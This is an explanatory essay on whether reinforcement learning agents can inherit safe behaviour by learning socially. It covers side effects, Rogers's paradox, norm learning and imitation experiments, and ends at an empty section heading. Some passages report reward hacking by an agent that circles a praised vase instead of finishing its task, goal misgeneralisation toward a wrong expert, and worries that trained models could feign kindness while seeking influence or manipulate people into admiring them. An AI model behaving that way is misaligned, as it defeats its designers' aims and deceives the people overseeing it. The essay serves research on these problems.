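# Social learning as a route to safe behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

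## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to learn socially?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Its designers write the rule that determines the reward, and the agent learns the rest from its own trials. In social learning, the agent also learns from what other agents do and how they react to it. In *Social Learning Through Interactions With Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) borrow a definition from the study of human culture, "learning that is influenced by the observation of another individual or their products". They note that much of machine learning already fits this definition, because a language model that learns to predict human text is learning to reproduce what people have written.

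### The room with the vase

Designers rarely manage to put everything they want into a reward. In a stock example from AI safety, which appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists scratched furniture and collisions with people alongside the broken vase. People take it for granted that a robot should avoid such harms, and no designer could list them all.

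A small version of the room is a grid of three rows and five columns. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row, the door is at the right end, and the vase stands in the cell halfway between them. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Entering the vase's cell breaks the vase but does not affect the reward.

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, describe problems of this kind as Markov decision processes, which have five components. A state describes the situation, here the robot's cell and whether the vase is whole. An action is a choice open to the robot, here one step up, down, left or right. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, though in this room the outcome is certain. A reward function assigns a number to what the robot does, and a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets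 how much weight future rewards have in the current decision. The robot's policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The best policy collects the most discounted reward over the long run.

With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives on the robot's nth move is worth 0.9 to the power n − 1 at the start. The straight line to the door takes four moves, so it is worth about 0.73. The shortest way round the vase (right, up, right, right, down, right) takes six and is worth about 0.59. The best policy under this reward therefore breaks the vase. If γ were 1, both routes would be worth exactly 1 and the robot would have no reason to prefer either. A small penalty for breakage would make the detour the better route. Since the robot enters the vase's cell on its second move, any penalty above about 0.15 would be enough.

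The robot does not have these figures when it starts. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The robot also has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A simple rule for this is ε-greedy: the robot takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Even if the reward includes a penalty for breaking the vase, a robot that learns only from its own trials finds out about the penalty by breaking the vase.

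Experiments support the arithmetic. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024), an agent had to fetch a key and reach an exit, with a vase on the shortest path. After ordinary Q-learning converged, the agent ran into the vase 215 times in 300 evaluation episodes, compared with 0 times when a language model supplied additional reward. The intended behaviour in such a room is to take the longer path, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) specifies for its own vase gridworld.

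A general ban on breaking things would be the wrong fix. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares breaking the vase with breaking the eggs needed to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a mistake. The robot lacks people's knowledge of which changes they mind.

### Watching others and hearing from them

The robot can gain this knowledge either by watching a person walk to the door and go round the vase, or by acting and receiving praise, a scolding or a correction. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task, from advice, which does not require the teacher to perform it. They divide the advice a teacher gives during the task into guidance about future actions ("go up here") and feedback about past actions. Feedback may be evaluative ("bad") or corrective ("you should have gone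 up").

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) define observational learning as an agent's ability to change its behaviour or acquire information as a result of observing another agent that shares its environment. The other agent need not be teaching, or even know it is being watched, and the learner need not copy it. They borrow the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's distinction between imitation, which is learning about behaviour from others, and non-imitative social learning, which is learning about the environment from them. For example, a robot that sees a visitor stumble into a vase can learn that vases shatter without breaking one itself.

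The idea of social learning comes from psychology. Miller and Dollard published the first substantial research on it in 1941. In their experiments, a model always chose one of two boxes, and children earned a reward by going to the same one. In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) objected that the model had only shown the children where to go, as a light might have done, and had taught them no new behaviour. A theory that requires imitation to be rewarded before it is learned also could not explain how people learn an act by watching and first perform it weeks later.

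Ten years earlier, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) had tested delayed imitation in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, with 72 nursery school children in three groups of 24. One group watched an adult punch, kick and hammer a large inflatable doll, another watched an adult play quietly with construction toys, and the third saw no adult. The experimenter then mildly frustrated each child by withdrawing some attractive toys, and observers scored twenty minutes of the child's play in a different room, without the adult. All but two of the children who had watched the attack reproduced its distinctive acts, which children in the other groups rarely did. Children who had watched a quiet man were less aggressive than those who had watched nobody, but watching a quiet woman made no such difference. The children learned violence by observation at least as well as calm,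 which complicates using observation to teach safe conduct.

In Bandura's later account, observers must attend to the model, remember what the model did, be physically able to do it, and have some incentive to do it. The incentive matters more for performance than for learning, so a person may learn an act by watching but not perform it until there is a reason to. Bandura also held that seeing others punished can inhibit an observer, so scolding one person may teach both that person and everyone who sees it.

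Surveys of social learning in AI still draw on this kind of psychology. Hillier and colleagues follow Michael Tomasello's division into imitative learning, instructive learning (a more expert party gives feedback, explanations, demonstrations or a graded series of tasks) and collaborative learning, where nobody is the expert and the learners progress together. *Social Neuro AI* (2021) instead ranks types of social learning by complexity. The simplest is association with other agents' actions, followed by learning the value of a stimulus from others and learning how objects work by watching others use them, with imitation further up.

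### From channels to training methods

Behavioural cloning treats learning by watching as supervised learning. Designers record what a demonstrator does in each situation and fit a policy that predicts the action from the situation, without using a reward. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) traces the method to work by Pomerleau.

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from a demonstrator's behaviour, but it infers the reward the demonstrator seems to pursue and then trains the learner on that reward. *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022) contrasts this with imitation learning, which reproduces the behaviour directly. The inference is ambiguous because many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

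Reward shaping adds extra reward to the task reward to guide learning. When a person's praise or blame is given as a number H, the robot learns from R + H instead of the task reward R. Some additions provably leave the best policy unchanged, while others change it.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward signal while defeating its purpose, and an agent can do this with praise. Suppose a well-meaning person gives the robot 0.2 for every step that ends in one of the eight cells around the unbroken vase. The six-move detour is then worth about 1.41, including praise. Circling the vase forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy never reaches the door.

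### A behaviour, a value or a norm

Even if the training works and the robot goes round the vase and out of the door, it could have learned any of three things from the people in the room. It may have learned a behaviour, which is a set of moves that leads round the middle cell. It may have learned a value, that broken vases are bad however they get broken. Or it may have learned a norm, that the people here object to breakage.

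A "value" here is something that counts for or against an outcome. An agent can hold one as a term in its reward function, such as a penalty on broken vases. In reinforcement learning the word usually refers to expected reward, the quantity that Q estimates.

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour that a group enforces. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) treats normative behaviour as behaviour that conforms to what a society expects. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) defines a norm as a logical formula that states when an agent may or may not perform an action and what follows if it does. The paper separately calculates how well a norm serves a value, based on whether applying the norm moves the world into states that rank higher under that value. For example, if the value is keeping a vase intact, a rule against running near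 the vase serves it, but a rule against touching the vase does not, because it stops someone from catching the vase as it falls.

An agent can learn norms through either channel. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews value alignment and norm alignment as separate bodies of work. It describes a method by Kasenberg and Scheutz that infers norms from a demonstrator's observed behaviour and writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time.

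An agent makes the same six moves in the training room whether it has learned the behaviour, the value or the norm. No test in that room can show which it has learned, but tests in two other scenes can. In the first, the vase has been moved up one cell, so it stands on the old detour and the straight line is clear. The second is a potter's workshop, where a rejected pot in the middle cell is due to be smashed for clay, and the potters object only if someone steps on the tiles drying around it.

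| What the robot acquired | Training room | Vase moved onto the detour | Potter's workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the recorded moves | Goes round; vase whole | Repeats the detour; breaks the vase | Goes round; treads on the tiles |
| Value: a penalty on broken vases and pots | Goes round; vase whole | Takes the straight line; vase whole | Goes round; treads on the tiles |
| Norm: avoid what people here object to | Goes round; vase whole | Takes the straight line; vase whole | Goes through the pot, once it has learned the local rule |

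The copied moves fail as soon as the furniture is moved, at least if every recorded pair came from the same room. The penalty still works after that change, but it gives the robot no way to notice that the potters have other concerns. Following the local norm suits the potters, but the robot then behaves only as well as the group's standards require, and a robot new to the workshop has to learn the norm before it can follow it.

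A simulation by Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, shows a related distinction within the learner. Their agents searched a grid maze for rewards, with an expert present for the first ten episodes and absent for the next ten. Some learners favoured moves that brought them closer to the expert, while others added a bonus to their own Q estimates for the actions they saw the expert take. Among agents with no internal map of the maze, the followers' performance fell sharply once the expert left and was worse than that of agents that had never had an expert, while the bonus learners' performance held steady. Followers with a map kept improving and ended ahead of bonus learners with or without a map. The task was foraging, with nothing to break, so the result is about competence and provides little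 evidence about safety.

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* points out that an agent learning values by observation may not learn the importance of not doing something, because demonstrations may fail to convey it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built a pair of rooms that show how this happens. In each, a person called Alice has been moving about before the robot arrives. The robot's instructions mention a purple door but do not mention a vase. The robot sees only the state in which Alice left the room, and infers which rewards would have led her to leave it that way.

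In one room, Alice could easily have walked into the vase, so finding it intact was evidence that she cared about not breaking it. The robot inferred a penalty on broken vases and went around it. In the other room, the vase was on the robot's path but far from any sensible route for Alice, so she would have left it intact whether or not she minded breaking it. Because the robot knew where she had started, it inferred a weight close to zero on broken vases and walked through the vase.

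## Why expect safe behaviour to be inherited from others?

The robot learned nothing useful about vases in Alice's second room, but people who hope that agents can inherit safe behaviour have three main arguments. First, other people have already made the dangerous mistakes, so a learner need not repeat them. Second, most norms are unwritten, so a designer cannot supply them as a list. Third, children acquire much of their morality from the people who raise them, which shows that at least some learners can acquire norms from others.

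### Other people's mistakes

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, gives lower risk as the first advantage of learning by watching, because an observer can find out about dangerous behaviour without trying it. Hewson adds that the behaviour observed is often already well practised, so a few examples can teach a lot.

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes two expeditions to King William Island in the Arctic. Ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships there in 1846. His expedition had set out with a select crew and three years of food, but the men did not learn how to live there and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island in 1903 and 1904, sought them out, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt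 seals and manage dog sleds, and survived with his whole crew. Inuit knowledge also includes how to tell from the colour and texture of sea ice where it is safe to travel, which would be dangerous to learn by trial and error.

Amundsen learned skills from the Netsilik and later used them to race Robert Scott to the South Pole, an aim the Netsilik did not share. An artificial agent could likewise become more capable by copying people without coming to care about what they care about. Hewson similarly argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a language model based on people's judgements of its answers, trains the model to act kindly without giving it a motive to be kind. On this view, a model that sought influence could learn to look altruistic while pursuing it.

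Skill is enough for some kinds of safety. A robot that can recognise thin ice will stay off it when pursuing almost any goal, because falling through would stop it from achieving that goal. But breaking someone else's vase does not interfere with the robot's goals, so knowing how to avoid breaking it does not give the robot a reason to do so.

### Rogers's model of copying

Copying has a weakness even as a way to gain skills, because what others know goes out of date. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, starts with the example of rats choosing food. A rat that tries everything gets a broad diet but occasionally eats poison, while a rat that copies an elder avoids most of the poison but misses new foods. Rogers modelled an imaginary species to see which habit evolution would favour.

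The environment has two possible states, and a different behaviour is right in each. An animal's fitness, meaning its reproductive success, is w + b if it behaves correctly and w − b if it does not. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely.

Individual learners always discover the current state, but the effort reduces their fitness by bc, leaving it at w + b(1 − c) regardless of how many others copy.

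Social learners copy a random member of the previous generation, at no cost in the simplest version. That animal may itself have copied another, but every chain of copying leads back to one that checked the environment. If p is the share of social learners, the probability that the check took place τ generations ago is p^(τ−1) × (1 − p). The copied behaviour is still right if nothing has disturbed the environment since, which has probability (1 − u)^τ. After a disturbance it is no better than a guess and adds nothing on average. Summing over all values of τ gives a copier's fitness:

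w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

While copiers are rare, almost everyone they copy has just checked, so they get fresh information without checking for themselves and do better than individual learners. As copying spreads, information passes through longer chains of copiers and gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would be checking, and copying would work no better than guessing. Natural selection increases the share of copiers until the two kinds of learner do equally well. Because the fitness of individual learners has not changed, the population ends up no better off than if copying had never evolved. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox.

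The table applies the formulas to two cases, both with w = b = 1. The first uses the values from Rogers's illustration, and the second has a smaller penalty for checking and a more stable environment.

| | c = 0.9, u = 0.8 | c = 0.5, u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of an individual learner | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Fitness of the first copier | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Share of copiers at equilibrium | 56% | 89% |
| Everyone's fitness at equilibrium | 1.1 | 1.5 |
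| Copiers behaving correctly | 55% | 75% |
| Whole population behaving correctly | 75% | 78% |

The bottom row matters most for safety. With no copiers, every animal behaves correctly, but at equilibrium about a quarter do not. The copiers are no worse off only because they save the effort of checking. If wrong behaviour also hurt bystanders, the spread of copying would harm them without benefiting the population.

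The paradox arises because the number of animals that copy depends on what benefits each individual. Someone in charge of a fleet of robots could stop the spread of copying earlier. In the second case, holding copiers at 60% would raise average fitness to about 1.67. Competing developers who each saved money by copying the others' systems would be in much the same position as Rogers's animals.

Economists have found a similar problem. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* explains that people who can see the results of each other's experiments have a reason to let others experiment, so the group explores too little. Several studies with human players found less exploration in groups, but the evidence is mixed.

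Rogers warned that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, because the success of such behaviour depends on what others are doing. The model therefore applies better to learning facts about the world from others, such as which ice will hold, than to copying norms.

### Whom to copy, and when

Rogers also listed features missing from the model that might let culture benefit a group. Learners might favour successful individuals or useful behaviours, improve on what they copy, or choose between copying and checking depending on how good their information is.

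Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied a learner that copies first and then learns for itself if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. This strategy always does better than pure copying and usually does better than pure individual learning. Once it is common, neither can replace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying takes far more resources than individual learning.

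*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 agents in a world where the best behaviour changes with probability 0.01 at each step. An agent learning alone succeeds about 63% of the time, after accounting for the penalties of learning. In the long run, about 58% of the population has the right behaviour, whether or not agents can simply copy each other. An agent that copied a random member of that population, and experimented only if the copied behaviour was wrong, would end up right about 84% of the time (1 − 0.42 × 0.37).

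They then added an AI system that learned from the whole population and that any agent could copy for free. The long-run figure stayed at 58%, even when agents could copy the AI only if doing so was likely to work better than learning alone, although they then relied on it much less. The figure rose when agents copied the AI, checked the result and relearned where necessary, though it rose less in a rapidly changing world.

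This remedy depends on the learner recognising that a copied behaviour is wrong. A hunter with a bad technique goes hungry and can try another, but a robot with a bad route finds out by breaking the vase, which is the accident that copying was supposed to prevent. Hewson suggests simulating a behaviour before trying it in a new setting, which makes the check harmless but only as reliable as the simulation.

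The Leakey Foundation's *Culture the engine of human adaptation* recommends individual learning where it is easy and accurate, and copying where information from the environment is poor, or is difficult or risky to get. For a robot, that means experimenting where it can undo the result and copying people where it cannot. Rogers's model implies that the robot should also keep what it has copied up to date.

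Choosing whom to copy is harder. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* reports at least 26 documented strategies, including copying the majority and copying successful people. In the room with the vase, the person who walks straight through the vase reaches the door fastest, so an agent that copies successful people could learn to do the same.

Copying older people has a related limitation. Deffner and McElreath found that adding age groups to a model of social learning does not resolve Rogers's paradox by itself, but copying can work much better with demographic filtering, in which people with poorly adapted behaviour are less likely to survive. Survival filters out mistakes that kill the person who makes them, but not mistakes that hurt only other people. To find considerate demonstrators for an agent to copy, a designer has to look at how their behaviour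 affects others, which already requires some idea of what counts as harm.

### Norms that nobody has written down

One argument for learning norms from people is that norms are hard to list. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue that hand-coding even the knowledge behind a child's intelligence "borders on the impossible". Boyd and colleagues add that people often do not understand why their tools, beliefs and practices work, so a designer could not get a full explanation just by asking them.

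A list would therefore be incomplete, but so may demonstrations be, as with the vase that was never in Alice's way.

Hadfield's (2025) answer, in the talk *Alignment is social*, is to pay attention to how people react. Hadfield imagines hiring a person on the same terms as the box-moving robot, at a dollar a box. While the employer is out, a vase appears in the way, and the worker walks round it. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker can imagine that if they broke it, the employer would dock their pay or fire them, and people in the community would think less of them. The worker fills in the contract's missing terms by predicting how others would respond.

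Hadfield contrasts this with the usual picture of alignment, in which values are preferences inside individual people's heads. Developers try to extract these preferences by asking people which of two answers is better, or take values from a written document such as a constitution, and then train a model on the result. Hadfield thinks this picture is wrong about people and unsafe as a basis for AI. She argues that human groups hold together because their members share judgements about which actions are acceptable and enforce them, including by punishing offences that did not harm them personally. These judgements shape what individuals value. The ICML abstract of *Alignment is social* describes the processes that produce the judgements as informal or formal institutions. In the talk, these range from a conversation round a fire to a court.

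The two views lead to different training targets. If values belong to individuals, an agent needs an accurate record of them, but if values depend on shared judgements, it needs what Hadfield calls normative competence, the general ability to work out what a group accepts. A person who joins an unfamiliar community can usually do this, and Hadfield's group is testing whether artificial agents can too. Hadfield thinks agents should watch what people punish as well as what people do, because punishment sustains the norms.

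An audience member asked whether developers could extract the model of these norms that each person already has. Hadfield agreed that people have such models, but replied that the norms keep changing, as they did with mask-wearing during Covid, so an agent has to keep observing. A copied judgement can go out of date, as in Rogers's model.

An agent that fits in with a group behaves only as well as that group does, so people would still have to decide which groups and institutions it should follow. Another questioner worried that institutions which rely on AI agents could drift away from human interests. Hadfield answered that an agent can follow human institutions without having a say in them, and that people still have to choose whether to give it a say.

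### What children bring with them

Upbringing is the most familiar example of values passing from one mind to another. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, a post on LessWrong (a web forum where people discuss AI safety), Viteri imagines an AI with a loving family, peers to play with and a wider society to join. Viteri argues that a sufficiently capable AI's training data and training procedure matter more than its hardware, architecture and learning algorithm.

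A commenter on *Nature < Nurture for AIs* replied that a family is an environment, which would teach a rock nothing, and that it becomes training data only once someone specifies how events in it turn into rewards or losses.

*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (Byrnes, last revised January 2026) develops this objection for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns the way a human brain does. Byrnes proposes that good values come from suitable innate social drives combined with suitable experience. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees, which lack human social drives, from birth with affection and firm boundaries, and some of these experiments have ended in terrible injuries. Byrnes quotes an older essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Kindness is not sneezed into an AI by miraculous contagion from its programmers." Children show that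 a learner with human drives can acquire morality from others, so designers would need to build something that serves the same function as those drives.

Byrnes describes two such drives in a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. "Sympathy Reward" makes a person feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. A powerful AI with only this drive could end up keeping everyone permanently drugged. "Approval Reward" applies when the friend is thinking about that person, and over time it produces pride, a self-image and a wish to follow norms. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

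Upbringing still matters on this view. Byrnes points out that people raised in very different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. But raising an AGI at human speed could be impractical. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could get twenty years' worth of experience in about a week, and waiting for people to respond would take up most of the training time. Byrnes suggests that the AGI could learn mainly by watching videos, perhaps with labels showing which characters deserve admiration.

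A learner can also do harm before it has learned to behave safely. Toddlers hit people, but they are too weak to do much damage. Yudkowsky considered it stupid and dangerous to build an AI that tests its limits by misbehaving when it could ask instead. Developers could keep a system weak until it had learned to behave, but they would then have to decide when to give it more power, having seen only how it behaved when it was weak.

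Byrnes presents the same worry as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that the desire for approval keeps people honest because others might catch them, and that a far more powerful AI would not fear being caught. It might even brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist replies that pride can motivate people without a real audience, since they care how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character. The pessimist answers that people often go wrong when they are isolated or hold unchecked power over others. Hadfield's account has the same problem, because a group cannot enforce its norms on a member it cannot punish.

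## Do reinforcement learning agents learn by watching others?

To inherit safe behaviour from the people around them, agents would have to pay attention to those people. Children do, but an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no built-in tendency to do so. Other agents are part of its surroundings, and it learns to use what it sees of them only if doing so increases its reward.

### Following a teacher to a hidden goal

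Borsa and colleagues tested whether this incentive is enough. They put a learner and a scripted teacher in a grid of two rooms. The goal was in one of the eight corners and moved between episodes, but the teacher always knew where it was. The learner earned reward only when it reached the goal, not for staying near the teacher or copying it. It learned with A3C, a standard algorithm that has no component for modelling other agents.

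When the learner could see the goal, the teacher's presence affected neither its final performance nor how fast it learned. When the goal was hidden, the learner at first did no better with the teacher than alone, but it later began to use the teacher's movements and reached the goal in fewer steps. In a layout with two more rooms, lone agents that could not see the goal sometimes failed to find it, while agents with a teacher found it almost immediately.

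In another version, the learner saw only a small window around itself and had to keep the teacher in view. It learned to seek out the teacher and follow it to the goal. This behaviour also worked without further training in a nine-room layout the learner had never seen.

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in these results learners beat lone agents only when the teacher used information hidden from the learners. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, explain this limit with a short proof. The proof covers an agent that sees the full state of its environment, keeps a separate estimate for every state, and receives rewards that do not depend on what the expert does. Such an agent already sees everything that determines its reward,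 so observing the expert's behaviour cannot improve its estimate of any action.

The robot in the room with the vase is in this position because it can see both the vase and the door, and its reward depends only on reaching the door. Watching any number of people walk round the vase doesn't help it earn more reward, so its best policy is still to go straight to the door.

### Why seeing an expert can teach nothing

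Ndousse and colleagues studied experts who have more skill than novices but no private information. In their example, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. There are plenty of keys and the door closes behind each agent, so the expert cannot make the task easier for anyone else. It can only show the novice an open door, which the novice would rarely bring about by moving at random.

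Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a neural network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest form, the direction of the adjustment is

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) R_t

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took at step t, and R_t is the discounted reward that followed. If the novice does not reach the goal, every R_t is 0 and so is the whole sum. The expert could have opened the door a hundred times in full view, and the novice's policy would not change.

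Q-learning has a similar problem. As long as no reward arrives, its updates push all the value estimates towards zero. When the novice then sees the open door, the target for its estimate is r + γ max Q(s′, a′) = 0 + γ × 0 = 0. The network can match this target by outputting zero for every state and action, without representing how the door came to be open. Early in training, while the estimates are still small random numbers, the updates do link each state to the one that follows it, but this effect disappears as the estimates shrink.

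To repair this, Ndousse and colleagues gave the network a second task that does not depend on reward. Extra layers predict the agent's next observation, ŝ_(t+1), from its current observation and action, and training reduces the average error:

L = (1/T) Σ | s_(t+1) − ŝ_(t+1) |

A novice that has never seen the door open will predict the next image wrongly, and this error produces a gradient even if the episode brings no reward. The extra layers share the policy's encoding of what the agent sees, so the correction also changes the information the policy acts on. Because the expert appears in the image, the network has to anticipate the expert's moves to predict well. The loss does not require the novice to copy those moves, and the novice still learns from reward whether following the expert is worthwhile.

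### Letting the expert pay

To test the method, Ndousse and colleagues built Goal Cycle, a 13 by 13 grid with three identical goal tiles in random places. An agent earns a reward of 1 for the first tile it enters and for each later tile it enters in the correct order, but loses 1.5 for entering a tile out of order. It cannot see the order, which varies between episodes. Each agent's colour shifts from red towards blue as it collects reward and returns to red after a penalty, so a novice can see which agents are doing well.

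After the first tile, an agent that guesses which of the other two comes next receives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25. The guess also reveals the order for the rest of the episode, but an agent that has not yet learned to use this information gets only the average loss. Even the experts had to start training with a small penalty, which then grew.

The researchers trained agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, using five random seeds per condition. All the agents that trained alone, even those with the prediction loss, learned to enter one tile and stop, for a total reward of 1. Agents that trained among experts without an added loss did the same. This is partly because an agent that stops after one tile earns nothing from then on, so the steps in which it could be watching the expert contribute nothing to the gradient.

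When novices trained alongside experts with the prediction loss, some seeds matched or beat the experts, and others failed completely. A simpler loss, which trains the network to reconstruct the current observation, helped less. Ndousse and colleagues write that most seeds with the prediction loss beat the experts, but a caption in the same paper gives a count of four out of five for the reconstruction loss, so the exact number is unclear. When the experts were imperfect, novices still did better than agents trained alone, but only one seed in five beat its experts.

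The successful novices beat the experts by waiting at the start of an episode while the expert tried the tiles and took the penalties. Once the expert had found the order, the novices followed. Hewson claims this advantage for learning by watching, and it does make learning safer for the novice. But the expert still takes the penalties, and the novice's reward does not include the expert's losses.

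The novices' caution also depended on the penalty. When Ndousse and colleagues set it to zero, agents did not learn to rely on the experts.

### New surroundings and missing experts

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the trained agents, without further training, to three new environments with new experts. One was Goal Cycle with four tiles, which has six possible orders instead of two. The others were a set of four rooms and a maze, where walls hid a single goal. Agents that had learned to follow experts did better there than agents trained alone or by behavioural cloning on the original experts' recorded moves. The cloned agents scored below the original experts in all three environments. The original experts also did poorly in the four-tile version, where they kept entering tiles in the wrong order and ended with large negative scores.

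Novices still outperformed these alternatives in the maze when two randomly moving agents joined the experts. The novices had learned to find out what to do from whichever agents were experts, a skill that is more adaptable than a copied route.

Agents could also become dependent on the experts they learned from. Ndousse and colleagues followed one successful seed through training. At first it could solve the three-tile task alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it relied on the experts and stopped exploring without them. Without its teacher, the learner in Borsa and colleagues' experiment waited in its starting room unless it could already see a goal, although it had crossed the other rooms many times. Standing still is harmless on a grid but might be dangerous for a car in traffic.

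Both groups reduced this dependence by making the expert less available. Borsa and colleagues hid the teacher with a probability that rose in steps from 0.25 to 1, and the learner learned to reach the goal alone. Ndousse and colleagues switched their agent to a mixture of 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts. It then performed better alone than agents that had only trained alone, and it could still use experts when they were present. They report this result for a single seed and did not explore other mixtures thoroughly.

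### Remembering a demonstration

An agent trained in this way still cannot watch a new route once and repeat it after the demonstrator has left. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to do this, first in a 2022 preprint and then in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). Their environment, GoalCycle3D, replaces the tiles with coloured spheres in a simulated landscape with hills and obstacles. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. It can go round the correct cycle in either direction, but with five spheres a random order has only a one in twelve chance of being correct.

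The team removed ingredients from the training to see which ones the agents needed:

| Ingredient | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next | The agent scores nothing |
| Expert | A scripted bot that knows the order visits the spheres | The agent avoids the spheres and scores nothing |
| Attention loss | During training, the agent has to predict where the expert is relative to itself | The agent ignores the expert and scores nothing |
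| Expert dropout | The expert disappears and reappears at random within an episode | The agent follows but does not remember |
| Automatic domain randomisation | The range of worlds widens as the agent improves | The agent hardly learns when it trains only on the most complex worlds |

To measure what an agent took from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues compared its scores in three conditions: with the expert present throughout (A_full), present for the first half of the episode (A_half), and absent (A_solo). With E as the expert's own score, their measure of cultural transmission is

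CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

Suppose the expert scores 10. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 10, 5 and 0, which gives a CT of 0.75. An agent that also remembers scores 10, 10 and 0, which gives a CT of 1. An agent that can do the task without help scores 10 every time, so its CT is 0, the same as for an agent that never learns anything.

In a small, empty world, one agent passed through all these stages. It wandered, then learned to follow (CT near 0.75), then learned to remember (CT near 1). Its CT then fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising, because it had learned to work out the order by experiment. No agent learned to experiment this way without first learning from an expert. In the full training procedure, the worlds became harder as the agent improved, so it kept learning from the expert and its CT stayed between about 0.75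 and 0.85.

The recall test had ten consecutive trials of 900 steps, with the expert present only in the first. The full agent kept up a good score for several trials after the expert left, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained without expert dropout could not do so even in the second trial. The full agent also remembered routes from recordings of one human player, a member of the team, though it had never trained on human data.

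Either direction round the cycle was correct, so the team compared the agent's direction with the expert's to check that the information came from the demonstration. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. The researchers did not move the spheres when the expert left, so they could not tell whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or only a path over the ground.

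### Following the wrong expert

The same agent copies mistakes just as faithfully. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order and left, the agent kept repeating that order. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing points, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received. It scored far lower than an agent that moved at random.

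Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The reward in training was correct, since the agent earned it only by visiting the right spheres. But every expert it met there knew the right order, so following the other player earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in order, and training could not separate the two goals.

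Clumsy experts caused much less trouble than skilled experts performing the wrong task, which the agent could not cope with. According to the 2022 preprint, the agent could still work out and remember the right path when up to 30% of the bot's movement was noise, which it had never encountered in training. For future work, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of experts, including some whose aims differ from the agent's, so that it learns whom to trust. Whether this would work for this agent remains a conjecture.

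Indiscriminate copying is a larger risk in a group of agents. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that learn quickly from one another can also spread harmful behaviour quickly.

Bhoopchand and colleagues list several assumptions behind their method, including that the agent can easily find its first reward and that none of its actions are irreversible. An agent that can break a vase violates the second assumption, because it can't undo the damage. In GoalCycle3D, by contrast, an agent that follows a bad expert loses some points but can recover them later.

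### When watching does not pay

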